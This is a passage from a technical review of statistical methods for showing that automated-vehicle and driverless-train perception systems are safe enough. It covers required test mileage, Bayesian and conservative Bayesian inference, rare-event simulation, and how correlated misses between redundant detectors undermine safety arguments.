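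The argument that such tests take too long predates automated cars. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft software that may fail with a probability of 10<sup>−9</sup> in a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure would be 10<sup>10</sup> hours, so testers would wait over a million years on average to see one failure, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

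According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), an observer who knows only that software has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it even odds of running for another 1,000 hours without failing. Even odds for a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of failure-free observation, unless the observer had strong reasons for confidence before testing began.

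*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how much test driving it takes to verify a low death rate for automated cars. In 2013, American traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. Showing at 95 percent confidence that an automated car is no worse takes 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years for 100 cars driving round the clock at 25 mph. Measuring a death rate of that size to within 20 percent takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

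One objection is that a fleet of 100 cars is arbitrary, because 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, answers that Kalra and Paddock asked whether to allow mass operation in the first place. A fleet that large can show that the cars were safe only after exposing the public to the risk.

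### At least 1.5 trillion labelled frames

Gottschalk and colleagues convert the distance into a number of labelled camera images. They assume that a tester needs only one frame for every 1 to 10 m of road, because consecutive frames are nearly identical.

| Assumption | Best case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Distance per fatal accident with human drivers | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km |
| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m |
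| Factor for statistical confidence | 3.0 (95%) | 9.2 (99.99%) |
| Required improvement on human drivers | 10 times | 100 times |
| Share of fatal accidents that perception may cause | 1/2 | 1/10 |
| Labelled frames needed | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion |

In the best case, the test needs the same 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> hours of driving, with one labelled frame for every 10 m. If each frame took five minutes to label at Germany's 2019 minimum wage, the labels would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of the country's economic output that year.

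The researchers say that several of these factors are guesses, so 1.5 trillion is an order-of magnitude estimate, not a strict minimum. Counting injuries instead of deaths would reduce it about a hundredfold. Gottschalk and colleagues kept frames without relevant road users because fatal accidents have begun in scenes that a human would have considered harmless.

Leaving such frames out would reduce the number to be labelled by only a factor of eight. With a stopped car every 500 m, the approaches in the stopped-car example take up 12 percent of the driving time, and those frames would still need labels.

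Testers can shorten the test more by counting events that happen more often than deaths. ISO 21448 allows a developer to divide the accepted rate of harm by the probability that hazardous behaviour leads to harm. If one hazardous miss pattern in ten ends in a collision and one such collision in 20 is fatal, a limit of 10<sup>−8</sup> deaths per hour allows 2 × 10<sup>−6</sup> patterns per hour, and the required test falls from 300 million hours to 1.5 million. Betschinske and colleagues warn that this division includes no confidence levels for the two probabilities. If one collision in five is actually fatal, the shorter test supports a limit of only 4 × 10<sup>−8</sup> deaths per hour, four times the intended limit.

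They reviewed ten ways of shortening road tests, including this one, and concluded that none can fully replace driving on real roads. They describe their ratings as subjective. Another possibility is to prove several detectors separately, but this depends on whether the detectors really fail independently.

### What passing the test does not show

Berk and colleagues show how much a test's confidence level can differ from the probability that a system is safe once it has passed. Suppose developers submit 1,000 systems, of which 200 are safe enough. If half of the safe systems and 5 percent of the 800 unsafe ones pass, the authorities release 100 safe systems and 40 unsafe ones. Of the 140 systems released, 29 percent are therefore not safe enough.

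In general, if α is the level of the test, s is the share of safe systems among the candidates and g is the probability that a safe system passes:

unsafe share of released systems = (1 − s) × α / [s × g + (1 − s) × α]

Berk and colleagues note that the formula is a simplification. It holds approximately if the unsafe systems are only slightly worse than the limit. A system with twice the permitted failure rate would complete the test without a failure only 0.25 percent of the time. If all 800 unsafe systems were that bad, two would pass, and the unsafe share would fall to 2 percent.

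The assumption about the safe systems is generous, though, because a system needs a failure rate less than a quarter of the limit to pass such a test half the time. Systems exactly at the limit pass 5 percent of the time, as do those slightly above it. If the 200 safe systems were all exactly at the limit, 10 would pass, along with 40 of the 800 unsafe ones. Unsafe systems would then make up 80 percent of those released, the same share as before the test.

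The result depends on what the developers submitted, so an assessor who wants the probability that a system is safe has to state an assumption about the submissions before the test begins.

### Planning a test with a prior

Bayesian inference does this with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates that describes the assessor's beliefs before the test. Berk and colleagues use a gamma distribution, because the update is then simple. With λ as the error rate, the prior is proportional to:

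λ<sup>a − 1</sup> × e<sup>−bλ</sup>

If the sensor makes x safety-relevant errors in t hours, the distribution keeps its form and only the two parameters change:

new a = a + x

new b = b + t

The best single estimate of the rate is then a divided by b. To plan a test, the engineer chooses how many errors to tolerate and finds the time t after which 95 percent of the new distribution lies below the target rate.

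For an assessor with no earlier knowledge, Berk and colleagues use the standard Jeffreys' prior, which sets a to 0.5 and b to almost zero. Showing that a system meets a target of 10<sup>−8</sup> errors per hour then takes 1.92 × 10<sup>8</sup> hours without an error, or 3.9 × 10<sup>8</sup> with one. This prior requires a third fewer error-free hours than the significance test, because it gives more weight to low rates than a flat prior does, although Berk and colleagues call it conservative. If a is 1, the two methods need the same number of hours.

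An assessor can enter earlier evidence through a and b. If a previous test of the same sensor lasted 10<sup>8</sup> hours without an error, b starts at 10<sup>8</sup> and only 0.92 × 10<sup>8</sup> hours of testing remain. The formula counts every earlier hour in full, including hours with different software or in easier weather, so the assessor has to decide which hours should count in full.

### Using the worst prior that fits the evidence

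Few assessors could defend an entire prior distribution, and conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) lets them specify less. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and Flynn, 2019) applies CBI to the mileage problem because a calculation based on mileage alone ignores the many precautions developers take before a car reaches the road.

The assessor starts with a partial belief, such as 90 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most the developer's engineering target of 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour. Many priors fit this belief, since it doesn't specify how the 90 percent is spread below the target or the 10 percent above it. The assessor then states the claim that the test should support, for example that the rate is at most 10<sup>−8</sup> per hour. After the test, the assessor uses CBI to find which of these priors gives the lowest confidence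 in the claim, and reports that confidence.

After a test without failures, the worst prior has a simple form. It places the whole 90 percent exactly at 10<sup>−9</sup>, where good software is most likely to have failed, and the other 10 percent just above 10<sup>−8</sup>, where bad software is most likely to have got through. With c as the prior confidence, ε as the engineering target, r as the claimed limit and t as the test length:

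guaranteed confidence = c × e<sup>−εt</sup> / [c × e<sup>−εt</sup> + (1 − c) × e<sup>−rt</sup>]

Solving this for 95 percent confidence in a limit of 10<sup>−8</sup> gives the following test lengths.

| Prior confidence in a rate of at most 10<sup>−9</sup> | Hours without a failure | Years for one car driving non-stop |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 37,000 |
| 80% | 1.7 × 10<sup>8</sup> | 20,000 |
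| 90% | 8.3 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 9,500 |
| 94% | 2.1 × 10<sup>7</sup> | 2,400 |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that CBI could reduce testing to a feasible level if confidence is already relatively high, and the table shows how high it would have to be. An assessor who starts at 50 percent confidence saves no testing compared with the significance test, and one who starts at 94 percent still needs 2,400 years of driving to gain one percentage point. The engineering target also has to be stricter than the claim. If both were 10<sup>−8</sup>, the guaranteed confidence would stay at 90 percent however long the test lasted.

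The prior confidence itself needs evidence. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer whose method has succeeded in all n earlier projects. If nothing else is known about the method's success rate, the probability that the next project succeeds is (n + 1) / (n + 2), so 90 percent confidence requires eight earlier successes. All eight products would have to be similar to the new one and have been shown to meet the same very low rate. No such record exists for a new kind of detector, so the 90 percent rests largely on expert judgement.

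*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* shows that a prior that gives the highest expected failure rate is not the one that gives the lowest confidence in an upper limit on that rate. An assessor who uses either prior for the other calculation gets an overly optimistic result.

### When a log does not separate false alarms from misses

Even the right worst-case prior can mislead if the record of failures lacks detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that checks each planned movement of a car and either allows it or intervenes. The monitor can raise a false alarm by intervening against a safe plan, or miss a danger by allowing an unsafe one.

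They describe a log of 50,000 decisions made under similar conditions, with 2 false alarms, 2 missed dangers and 49,996 correct decisions. If the monitor allowed a plan, the analyst can judge the decision by what happened next. If it intervened, the car's path changed, so the analyst has to reconstruct what would have happened without the intervention, usually by simulation.

Salako and Muhammad use this log only to illustrate the data and calculate no bound from it, but a simple calculation shows how much labeling failures by type can lower the bound. With 2 missed dangers in 50,000 decisions, the one-sided 95 percent upper bound is 1.3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> per decision. If the log recorded four failures without their type, a cautious assessor would have to assume that all four were missed dangers, which would raise the bound to 1.8 × 10<sup>−4</sup>.

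Salako and Muhammad show that in CBI the type matters even for the total failure probability, which counts false alarms and missed dangers together. In their example, an assessor is 90 percent confident that the monitor fails in at most 1.09 × 10<sup>−10</sup> of its decisions, and wants 95 percent confidence in a slightly higher limit. As long as no failure occurs, logs with and without types give the same result.

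Suppose the monitor has made about 9 × 10<sup>11</sup> correct decisions, enough for 95 percent confidence, and then fails once. The number of further correct decisions needed to restore that confidence depends on what the log records and what the assessor believes.

| What the log records | What the assessor rules out beforehand | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| A failure of unknown type | A total failure probability of zero | About 10<sup>10</sup> |
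| A false alarm or a missed danger | A probability below 10<sup>−15</sup> for either type | About 10<sup>13</sup> |
| A false alarm or a missed danger | A total failure probability of zero | No number is enough |

The reason is that CBI has to consider priors in which a good monitor fails almost exclusively through false alarms. Under such a prior, a missed danger is nearly impossible for a good monitor but quite possible for a bad one, so the assessor's confidence collapses after seeing one. If a good monitor is assumed to have exactly zero probability of missing a danger, a single miss proves that the monitor is bad, and no later success can change that. If the log doesn't distinguish missed dangers from false alarms, the assessor can't see this evidence and regains confidence about a thousand times too soon.

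The last row of the table is an extreme case, since few engineers would believe that a monitor can never miss a danger. The row above it is harder to dismiss, because although the floor of 10<sup>−15</sup> is arbitrary, it affects the required number of decisions only through a logarithm. By the same formula, a floor a thousand times higher would still require about 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> decisions.

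An assessor who has only an untyped log can get a conservative result. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the typed calculation for every possible division of the failures and using the lowest confidence. With four untyped failures, the assessor would run the calculation five times, assuming from zero to four missed dangers.

Dependence between decisions causes a further problem. Salako and Muhammad repeated the analysis with a Markov chain and an assessor who has some doubt that decisions are independent. As failure-free decisions accumulated, the guaranteed confidence rose at first and then fell towards zero. If decisions are dependent, a very long run without failures can mean the car has stayed in easy conditions, where even a poor monitor would succeed.

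Their bounds apply to decisions, not to collisions or hours of driving, and do not account for label errors. A bound on misses and false alarms combined is also of limited use for a detector, because a developer can often trade one for the other by moving a threshold. The calculation would have to bound the probability of missed dangers separately, which they consider possible.

### Making rare failures frequent in simulation

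Simulation costs less than driving, but plain simulation also needs many runs to estimate the rate of a rare event. If each run fails with probability μ, the relative error after N runs is about 1/√(Nμ). Estimating the stopped-car pattern rate of 1.15 × 10<sup>−5</sup> with a relative error of 10 percent would take 8.7 million runs.

Importance sampling simulates a worse detector and corrects for it afterwards. If p is the probability of a run with the real detector and q its probability in the simulation, the estimate is:

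failure probability ≈ (1/N) × sum over failed runs of p / q

In the stopped-car example, an analyst could raise the frame miss rate from 0.067 to 0.255, for an average of 14 misses in 55 frames. More than half the runs would then contain the hazardous pattern. A run with exactly 14 misses would count as 0.000076 of a run, because it is that much less likely at the original rate than at the raised one. About 460 runs at the raised rate would give the same precision as 8.7 million at the original rate.

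Importance sampling removes the error from having too few simulated runs, but not the error from having too few test frames. If the true frame miss rate is 0.110 instead of 0.067, the pattern rate is about 180 times higher. No number of simulated runs would reveal this, because they add no information about the detector.

For realistic systems, nobody knows in advance which detector misses to make more likely in simulation. Missing the car ahead at 10 m may cause a crash, but a miss at 100 m is unlikely to, so simulating it reveals little. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, trained a neural network to learn which ones to favour. They first ran a camera-based detector on KITTI images and fitted a perception error model, which predicts the chance of detecting a vehicle from its type, position, orientation and how much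 of it is hidden. They then simulated a car travelling at 70 km/h, 15 m behind another that suddenly brakes.

The method works in ten stages of 100 runs each. After each stage, it ranks the runs by how close they came to a crash and adjusts the detection probability at each distance to make the most dangerous runs more common. A final 100 runs provide the estimate. The results below are averages over ten repetitions.

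| How the simulated detector behaved | Final runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the error model | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Detected the car half the time | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10<sup>−48</sup> |
| Detected the car half the time | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10<sup>−44</sup> |
| With learned probabilities | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10<sup>−15</sup> |

The middle rows show how badly importance sampling can fail. Simulating a detector that misses at random produces many crashes, but nearly all of them come from sequences of misses that the real detector would hardly ever produce. The resulting estimate was more than 30 orders of magnitude below the learned one, yet its standard error was only 18 percent. A small standard error therefore does not prove that the simulation has sampled the most likely way to crash. The learned estimate had a standard error of 76 percent, and there is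 no true value to compare it with.

The figure of 5 × 10<sup>−15</sup> also depends on the error model. Innes and Ramamoorthy assume the model is well calibrated, and acknowledge that it leaves out weather, time of day and road surface. The simulation treats frames as independent once the model's variables are known. If one car in a million went undetected in every frame, the crash probability would be about 10<sup>−6</sup>, two hundred million times the estimate.

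Researchers have also directed the simulation in other ways. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (2018) learned which traffic situations are dangerous for a complete driving system. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) calculated the danger of each state with dynamic programming, which works backwards from the crash. Innes and Ramamoorthy point out that dynamic programming requires knowing how states change and being able to start the simulator from any state, and their own simulator allowed neither.

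*Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) avoids importance weights. Its method keeps the simulation runs that came closest to a failure, continues from variations of them, and repeats this with stricter thresholds each time. If a tenth of the runs passes each of 15 thresholds, the failure probability is 10<sup>−15</sup>. The method suits failures that build up over many frames, such as consecutive misses, and it outperformed plain and importance sampling in the paper's tests. Innes and Ramamoorthy say splitting needs so many additional runs that it is impractical with a slow simulator.

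*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two such methods to a commercial self-driving truck. In the tests, another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck while simulated noise distorted the truck's estimate of its position. The methods found failures where plain simulation found none, but measuring the failure rate is harder because it also requires the correct probability of the noise.

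Betschinske and colleagues judge that simulated road testing is not yet ready to replace real driving in a safety argument. For now, simulation may be most useful for finding which misses matter most, so that testers can collect real frames of those situations.

### What evidence survives a detector update

Developers retrain detectors far more often than every 34 years, so most versions will never complete a long test. Salako and Muhammad restrict their results to the period between significant updates. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even a small repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this fault could make the system. They see no way to gain confidence in the repair except to run the repaired software for a long time.

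In the stopped-car analysis, the hazardous pattern and the exposure stay valid after the detector is retrained. If the sensors are the same, the recordings and their labels also remain usable, so a tester can run the new detector on all 46,000 recorded approaches without driving or labelling again. The frame miss rates, the distribution of run lengths and any perception error model describe the old detector, so the tester has to estimate them again.

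However, reusing a test set weakens the evidence it provides. At 95 percent confidence, a Bonferroni correction for 20 versions doubles the number of approaches needed for a version that shows no hazardous pattern. The correction works only if the test results have not influenced the versions. Once engineers retrain the detector to fix misses they saw in the test, they need new recordings.

Betschinske and colleagues discuss a proposal to run new emergency-braking software on data recorded by older vehicles. The developer would have to show that false collision warnings are distributed the same way in that data as in data from the new vehicle. If they are not, no established method can correct the result.

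Hours driven with the old version count as evidence for the new one only if there is an argument that the new version is at least as good. If an assessor is 90 percent sure of that and knows nothing about how bad the new version could otherwise be, even a billion old hours cannot guarantee more than 90 percent confidence. Any further confidence has to come from driving the new version. If the old version is known to fail at most once in 10<sup>9</sup> hours, the earlier CBI calculation applies, and a claim of 10<sup>−8</sup> failures per hour needs another 83 million hours.

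Reliability growth models instead use the trend over successive versions. They fit a curve to the times between failures as engineers remove faults, and extrapolate it to the current version. Zhao and colleagues fitted such models to 51 months of data on human drivers taking over from Waymo's test cars, and found them potentially valuable for planning tests. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* argues that these models cannot support a safety claim alone, because reliability can also fall from one version to the next. It also argues that every version needs some driving on real roads.

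The trend also flattens because engineers tend to find the most frequent faults first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and repairing it reduces the failure rate by less. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure data of six programs to the reliability required of aircraft. Even if every repair succeeded, finding the last necessary fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

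Developers can limit the risk from a new version by starting with a small fleet and enlarging it as failure-free operation supports predictions of safety over more driving. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini formalised this policy in 2022. At each stage, the developer needs evidence of safety only for the driving planned next, which is far less evidence than a claim about the lifetime of a large fleet would need.

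## What can several detectors on one vehicle add?

Automated vehicles usually carry cameras, lidar and radar, and a developer can run a separate detector on each. Cassel, Bergenhem and colleagues (2020) argue in *On Perception Safety Requirements and Multi Sensor Systems for Automated Driving Systems* that perception can meet its safety requirements only with redundant sensors, but that it is hard to specify how much redundancy is enough.

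Having several detectors on one vehicle could make testing easier in two ways. If one detector finds most of the objects that another misses, the two will rarely miss the same object, and much shorter tests of each detector might be enough to show this. Testers can also compare the detectors' outputs to estimate how much each one misses, without anyone labeling the recordings. Both benefits depend on how often the detectors miss the same objects.

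### The probability that two detectors miss the same object

Suppose each of two detectors misses an object with probability p. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability p². Otherwise the covariance, which is the difference between the true joint probability and p², has to be added. The correlation ρ is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. Each standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)), so:

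P(both miss) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

With p = 10<sup>−3</sup> and ρ = 0.6, the probability that both detectors miss an object is 6 × 10<sup>−4</sup>, about 600 times the 10<sup>−6</sup> expected if their misses were independent. The second detector then catches only 40 percent of the objects that the first one misses. When misses are rare, ρ is almost exactly the probability that one detector misses an object that the other has missed.

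Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much independent detectors could shorten testing. Their most lenient target is one fatal perception failure in 5 billion km, or 2 × 10<sup>−10</sup> per kilometre. If the vehicle fails only when two independent detectors fail in the same kilometre, each may fail in 1.4 × 10<sup>−5</sup> of kilometres, the square root of the target. Showing that a detector meets this limit takes 261,000 km without a failure, and the number of labelled frames needed falls from 1.5 trillion to 52 million.

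Even a slight correlation removes most of this reduction in frames. The test needs 37 billion frames at ρ = 0.01 and, by the same formula, 2.2 trillion at ρ = 0.6. The second figure is more than a direct test of the whole system would need, because each detector needs its own test set and a stricter confidence level.

The developer would also have to prove that the correlation ρ is low enough to keep most of the saving, which means about as small as each detector's failure rate, 1.4 × 10<sup>−5</sup>. A correlation measured from N independent observations has a sampling error of about 1/√N, so confirming a value that small takes billions of kilometres. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude that proving independence takes about as much data as the direct test it was meant to replace.

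### Experiments with pairs of neural networks

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured how strongly the errors of neural networks are correlated. They trained pairs of small image classifiers and varied whether the two networks had the same training data, architecture and method of setting initial weights.

| Images | Correlation, same training data | Correlation, different training data |
|---|---|---|
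| Handwritten letters | 0.71 | 0.57–0.58 |
| Small photographs | 0.73–0.74 | 0.65–0.66 |

Changing the detectors' architecture or initial weights made almost no difference. Changing the training data helped more, but even the most dissimilar pairs of detectors had correlations of around 0.6.

The researchers then grouped the images by how uncertain the networks were. For pairs with different training data, the correlation was about 0.25 on the images where the networks were most uncertain and close to 1 where they were most confident. When one network was confidently wrong, the other nearly always was too. A monitor based on uncertainty or disagreement would not detect such errors. Some of them may be labeling mistakes, since a wrong label makes two correct networks appear to fail together.

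Training can make the networks' errors less correlated, but it can also make the networks less accurate. At least one of five ordinary networks classified the letter correctly in 96 percent of cases, whereas independent errors would have given almost 100 percent. Adding a moderate penalty for shared errors raised the figure from 96 to 97 percent. A strong penalty lowered the correlation further, but made several networks so inaccurate that the figure fell to 93 percent.

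Giving each network a different view of the object worked better. When five networks saw three-dimensional digits from five angles, the average correlation was about 0.25. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that the lowest correlations they observed would shorten the test by a factor of ten at most. They caution that their results do not apply directly to cameras, lidar and radar, which differ more than five views of a digit do. Their tasks were also much simpler than finding objects in traffic.

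### Cameras and lidar on real roads

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) compares a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on real sensor data from nuScenes. It records which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last two columns below are calculated from those counts.

| Distance | Camera missed | Lidar missed | Both missed | Both missed, if independent | Correlation |
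|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All objects | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

The correlations are lower than those of the image classifiers but far above the 0.01 that was enough to make the test impractical. Part of the overall correlation arises because distance makes detection harder for both sensors. The rest remains within each distance band, where other shared causes, such as one object hiding another, still affect both sensors.

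The sensors complement each other best on small objects. The share of objects that only the camera detected was 16.8 percent for traffic cones but 2.9 percent for trucks, so adding a camera to a lidar does little to improve detection of the large vehicles that matter in the stopped-car scenario.

These figures depend on the matching rule and on the pair of detectors. A detection counted only if its box overlapped the labelled one enough when seen from above, so a camera detector that found a car but misjudged its distance was counted as missing it. When Cao and colleagues substituted stronger detectors, the share of objects missed by both fell. They did not examine light or weather, which could make misses more or less correlated.

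Combining different models on one camera also leaves shared errors. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested this in simulated driving, counting both missed objects and false detections. On average, a single model got 19.4 percent of the objects in an image wrong. The share that every model got wrong fell to 9.6 percent with two different models and 4.4 percent with five. Running the same model on five cameras mounted side by side lowered the shared errors only to 9.7 percent. Models of similar design shared more errors than models of different designs.

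Part of this decline occurs because Nagao and Machida include each additional model's own false detections in the total, which lowers the share of common errors even if the models still miss the same objects. The combined output also improved much less than the decline in that share suggests. The best single model had an average precision of 0.588, and the best combination of four models under majority voting reached 0.609. Accepting every detection from all five models gave only 0.563, because their false detections added up.

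*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that it is reasonable to assume sensors fail independently when direct sunlight blinds a camera, because radar keeps working. But some faults affect several sensors at once. A calibration fault shifts the sensors' measurements relative to each other, so detections of the same object no longer line up, although each sensor still appears to work normally.

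### Shared misses that last

Shared misses matter most when they also last from frame to frame. Suppose the vehicle in the stopped-car example had two detectors, each with a frame miss rate of 0.067, and its tracker accepted a detection from either. The next table gives the probability of at least 14 frames in which both miss the car.

| Detectors | Frames with no detection | Pattern rate, frames independent | Pattern rate, each car always or never missed |
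|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.067 | 1.15 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 0.067 |
| Two, correlation 0.4 | 0.029 | 5 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 0.029 |
| Two, independent | 0.0045 | 5 × 10<sup>−21</sup> | 0.0045 |

Even a second detector whose misses have a correlation of 0.4 with the first's would cut the pattern rate about 20,000-fold if frames were independent, but only 2.3-fold if each car is either always or never missed. The second assumption is probably closer to the truth, because many causes of shared misses last for many frames. A tester can check this by running both detectors and counting complete encounters, as with a single detector.

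### A vote among three sensors

A vehicle that reacts to every detection from any sensor also brakes for every false one. Requiring several sensors to agree reduces false alarms but makes misses more likely. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018), a German conference paper on proving the reliability of perception, analyses a vote in which two of three sensors must confirm an object. The vehicle then misses the object if any two sensors miss it.

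Their example allows 10<sup>−9</sup> safety-critical misses per hour and treats each half-second as one decision. If the sensors are independent, each can fail up to 1.5 × 10<sup>−3</sup> times per hour, a rate testers could check in on the order of a thousand hours. Testing the whole system would take at least two billion hours.

Berk and colleagues say that errors of sensors with different physical principles should be only weakly dependent, and that this would still make the requirement for each sensor much easier to meet. Their model shows how weak the dependence has to be. When misses are rare, it gives approximately:

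system miss rate = sensor miss rate × ρ × (3 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

At a correlation of ρ = 0.01, each sensor may fail at most 3.4 × 10<sup>−8</sup> times per hour, which is 34 times the limit for the whole system. Checking that a sensor meets this rate would take about 90 million hours. If the sensors failed independently, each could fail at 1.5 million times the system limit. At ρ = 0.16, the lowest correlation in the nuScenes table, each may fail at only 2.6 times the system limit.

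The vote also depends on all three sensors working properly. Berk and colleagues note that darkness can impair cameras and dirt can impair lidar, and they consider a case in which, 20 percent of the time, only two sensors are available. If the vote still required two confirmations, a miss by either remaining sensor would cause the system to fail. Even with independent sensors, the system would fail about 6 × 10<sup>−4</sup> times per hour, 600,000 times the limit.

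### An obstacle detector for driverless freight trains

In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) used redundancy to argue that driverless freight trains could be safe enough with cameras alone. The trains they considered travel at up to 120 km/h on open track, where people and vehicles can get in the way. The tolerable hazard rate, the highest permitted rate of undetected obstacles, is 10<sup>−7</sup> per hour. This limit is less strict than it might be for a passenger train because a collision would endanger fewer people.

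The design has three modules, each with two channels, one using a neural network and the other conventional image processing. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does, and a voter brakes the train unless all three modules report a clear track. Apart from hardware faults, an obstacle therefore goes unnoticed only if all six channels miss it.

Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4 percent of obstacles, and that the train encounters an obstacle or degraded sensor data twice in 24 hours. If all channels are independent:

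one module: 0.04² = 0.0016

three modules: 0.0016³ = 4.1 × 10<sup>−9</sup>

hazard rate: (2/24) × 4.1 × 10<sup>−9</sup> = 3.4 × 10<sup>−10</sup> per hour

This is about 1/290 of the limit. The paper reports a rate of 6 × 10<sup>−5</sup> per hour for a single module, but its inputs give 1.3 × 10<sup>−4</sup>. This slip does not affect the final figure.

One proposed test of a channel's miss rate is based on the coupon collector's problem, the problem of how many random draws it takes to collect every kind of coupon. Here, each kind of coupon is a group of obstacle images. For the neural network, two images belong to the same group if one can be gradually changed into the other without changing the network's output. For the conventional channel, they belong to the same group if the program follows the same path when processing them.

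Testers draw obstacle images at random from a large database until every group has come up. An image that fits no group is a miss, and if there are many misses, engineers retrain the network. The testers then assume there is one more group, of obstacles the network cannot detect, and calculate how many draws would almost certainly reveal it. If those draws produce no such image, they conclude that the original groups were complete.

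With ten equally common groups, completing the set takes 29 draws on average. If an eleventh group makes up one obstacle in 1,000, the average rises to just over 1,000. Drawing that group at least once with 95 percent probability takes 3,000 draws, as the rule of three gives. The test can show how well the images cover the known groups, but to rule out a rare undetectable obstacle it needs at least as many images as a simple count of misses would. The database also has to contain such obstacles in realistic proportions.

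A miss rate of 4 percent is easy to verify, since about 75 obstacles without a miss would be enough. Showing that the channels are independent is much harder. To test for independence, Gleirscher and colleagues use software to identify the pixels that were essential to each channel's decision. They compare the two sets of pixels over many images with a chi-squared test, a standard check for statistical dependence. If they find dependence, engineers retrain or redesign the network. If they find none, they conclude that the channels' misses are independent too.

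That conclusion does not follow. One channel might recognise a car on the track by its wheels and the other by its roof, yet both could fail when the car is dark and the light is poor. Two good channels should also both rely on pixels that show the obstacle, so the test may find dependence between channels that seldom fail together. Nor does failing to find dependence prove that there is none. A more direct test would count the obstacles that both channels miss.

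The researchers do consider fog, snow and sandstorms. They expect at least one channel to detect that its images have become useless, which would stop the train. This safeguard covers images with no recognisable shapes, but not clear images of obstacles that are hard to recognise.

The following table recalculates the hazard rate with shared misses.

| Assumption | Undetected obstacles per hour |
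|---|---|
| All six channels independent (published) | 3.4 × 10<sup>−10</sup> |
| Correlation of 0.4 within each module, modules independent | 4.1 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| One obstacle in 100,000 is undetectable for all six channels | 8.3 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| All three modules miss the same obstacles | 1.3 × 10<sup>−4</sup> |

Only the published case meets the limit. A correlation of 0.24 within the modules would be enough to exceed it, even if the modules were independent of each other. Correlation low enough to meet the limit seems hard to achieve with six camera channels viewing the same track. With two obstacles a day, the limit allows all six channels together to miss at most 1.2 obstacles in a million. Verifying this directly would take 2.5 million obstacles without a joint miss, or more than 3,000 years of operation for one train.

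Gleirscher and colleagues note that the railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults. They therefore use ANSI/UL 4600, a newer standard for autonomous products that takes into account errors a network has learned. The extended report *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Peleska, Brüning and colleagues, 2023) adds an upper confidence limit for a network's error rate but keeps the independent channels.

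### Estimating misses without labels

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Testers can use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many objects two detectors both missed.

Suppose one detector finds 900 objects and another finds 800, of which 760 are the same, and there are no false detections. The second detector found 760 of the first one's 900 objects, or 84.4 percent. If it finds the same share of all objects, then the 800 it found are 84.4 percent of the total:

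total = 900 × 800 / 760 ≈ 947

The two detectors together found 900 + 800 − 760 = 940 different objects, so both missed about 7. The estimated miss rates, obtained without labelling any frames, are 5 percent for the first detector and 16 percent for the second.

The calculation assumes that the detectors miss objects independently. If some objects are hard for both to detect, more than 7 are missing, but the three counts can be the same.

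| Objects that really exist | Seen by neither | Correlation of misses | First detector's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 947 | 7 | 0 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 60 | 0.33 | 10% |
| 1,100 | 160 | 0.56 | 18% |

Nothing in the detectors' output distinguishes these rows. More recordings would narrow the sampling error around 947 without moving the estimate towards the truth.

The nuScenes counts show how large the error can be. Cao and colleagues tested a camera detector and a lidar detector. Of every 100 labelled objects, both detectors found 37.8, only the camera found 8.6 and only the lidar found 22.4. Capture-recapture would estimate that both detectors missed 8.6 × 22.4 / 37.8, or about 5, but the labels show that both missed 31. Treating the distance bands separately does not solve the problem, since within 10 m the method estimates 2 when the labelled count is 5.

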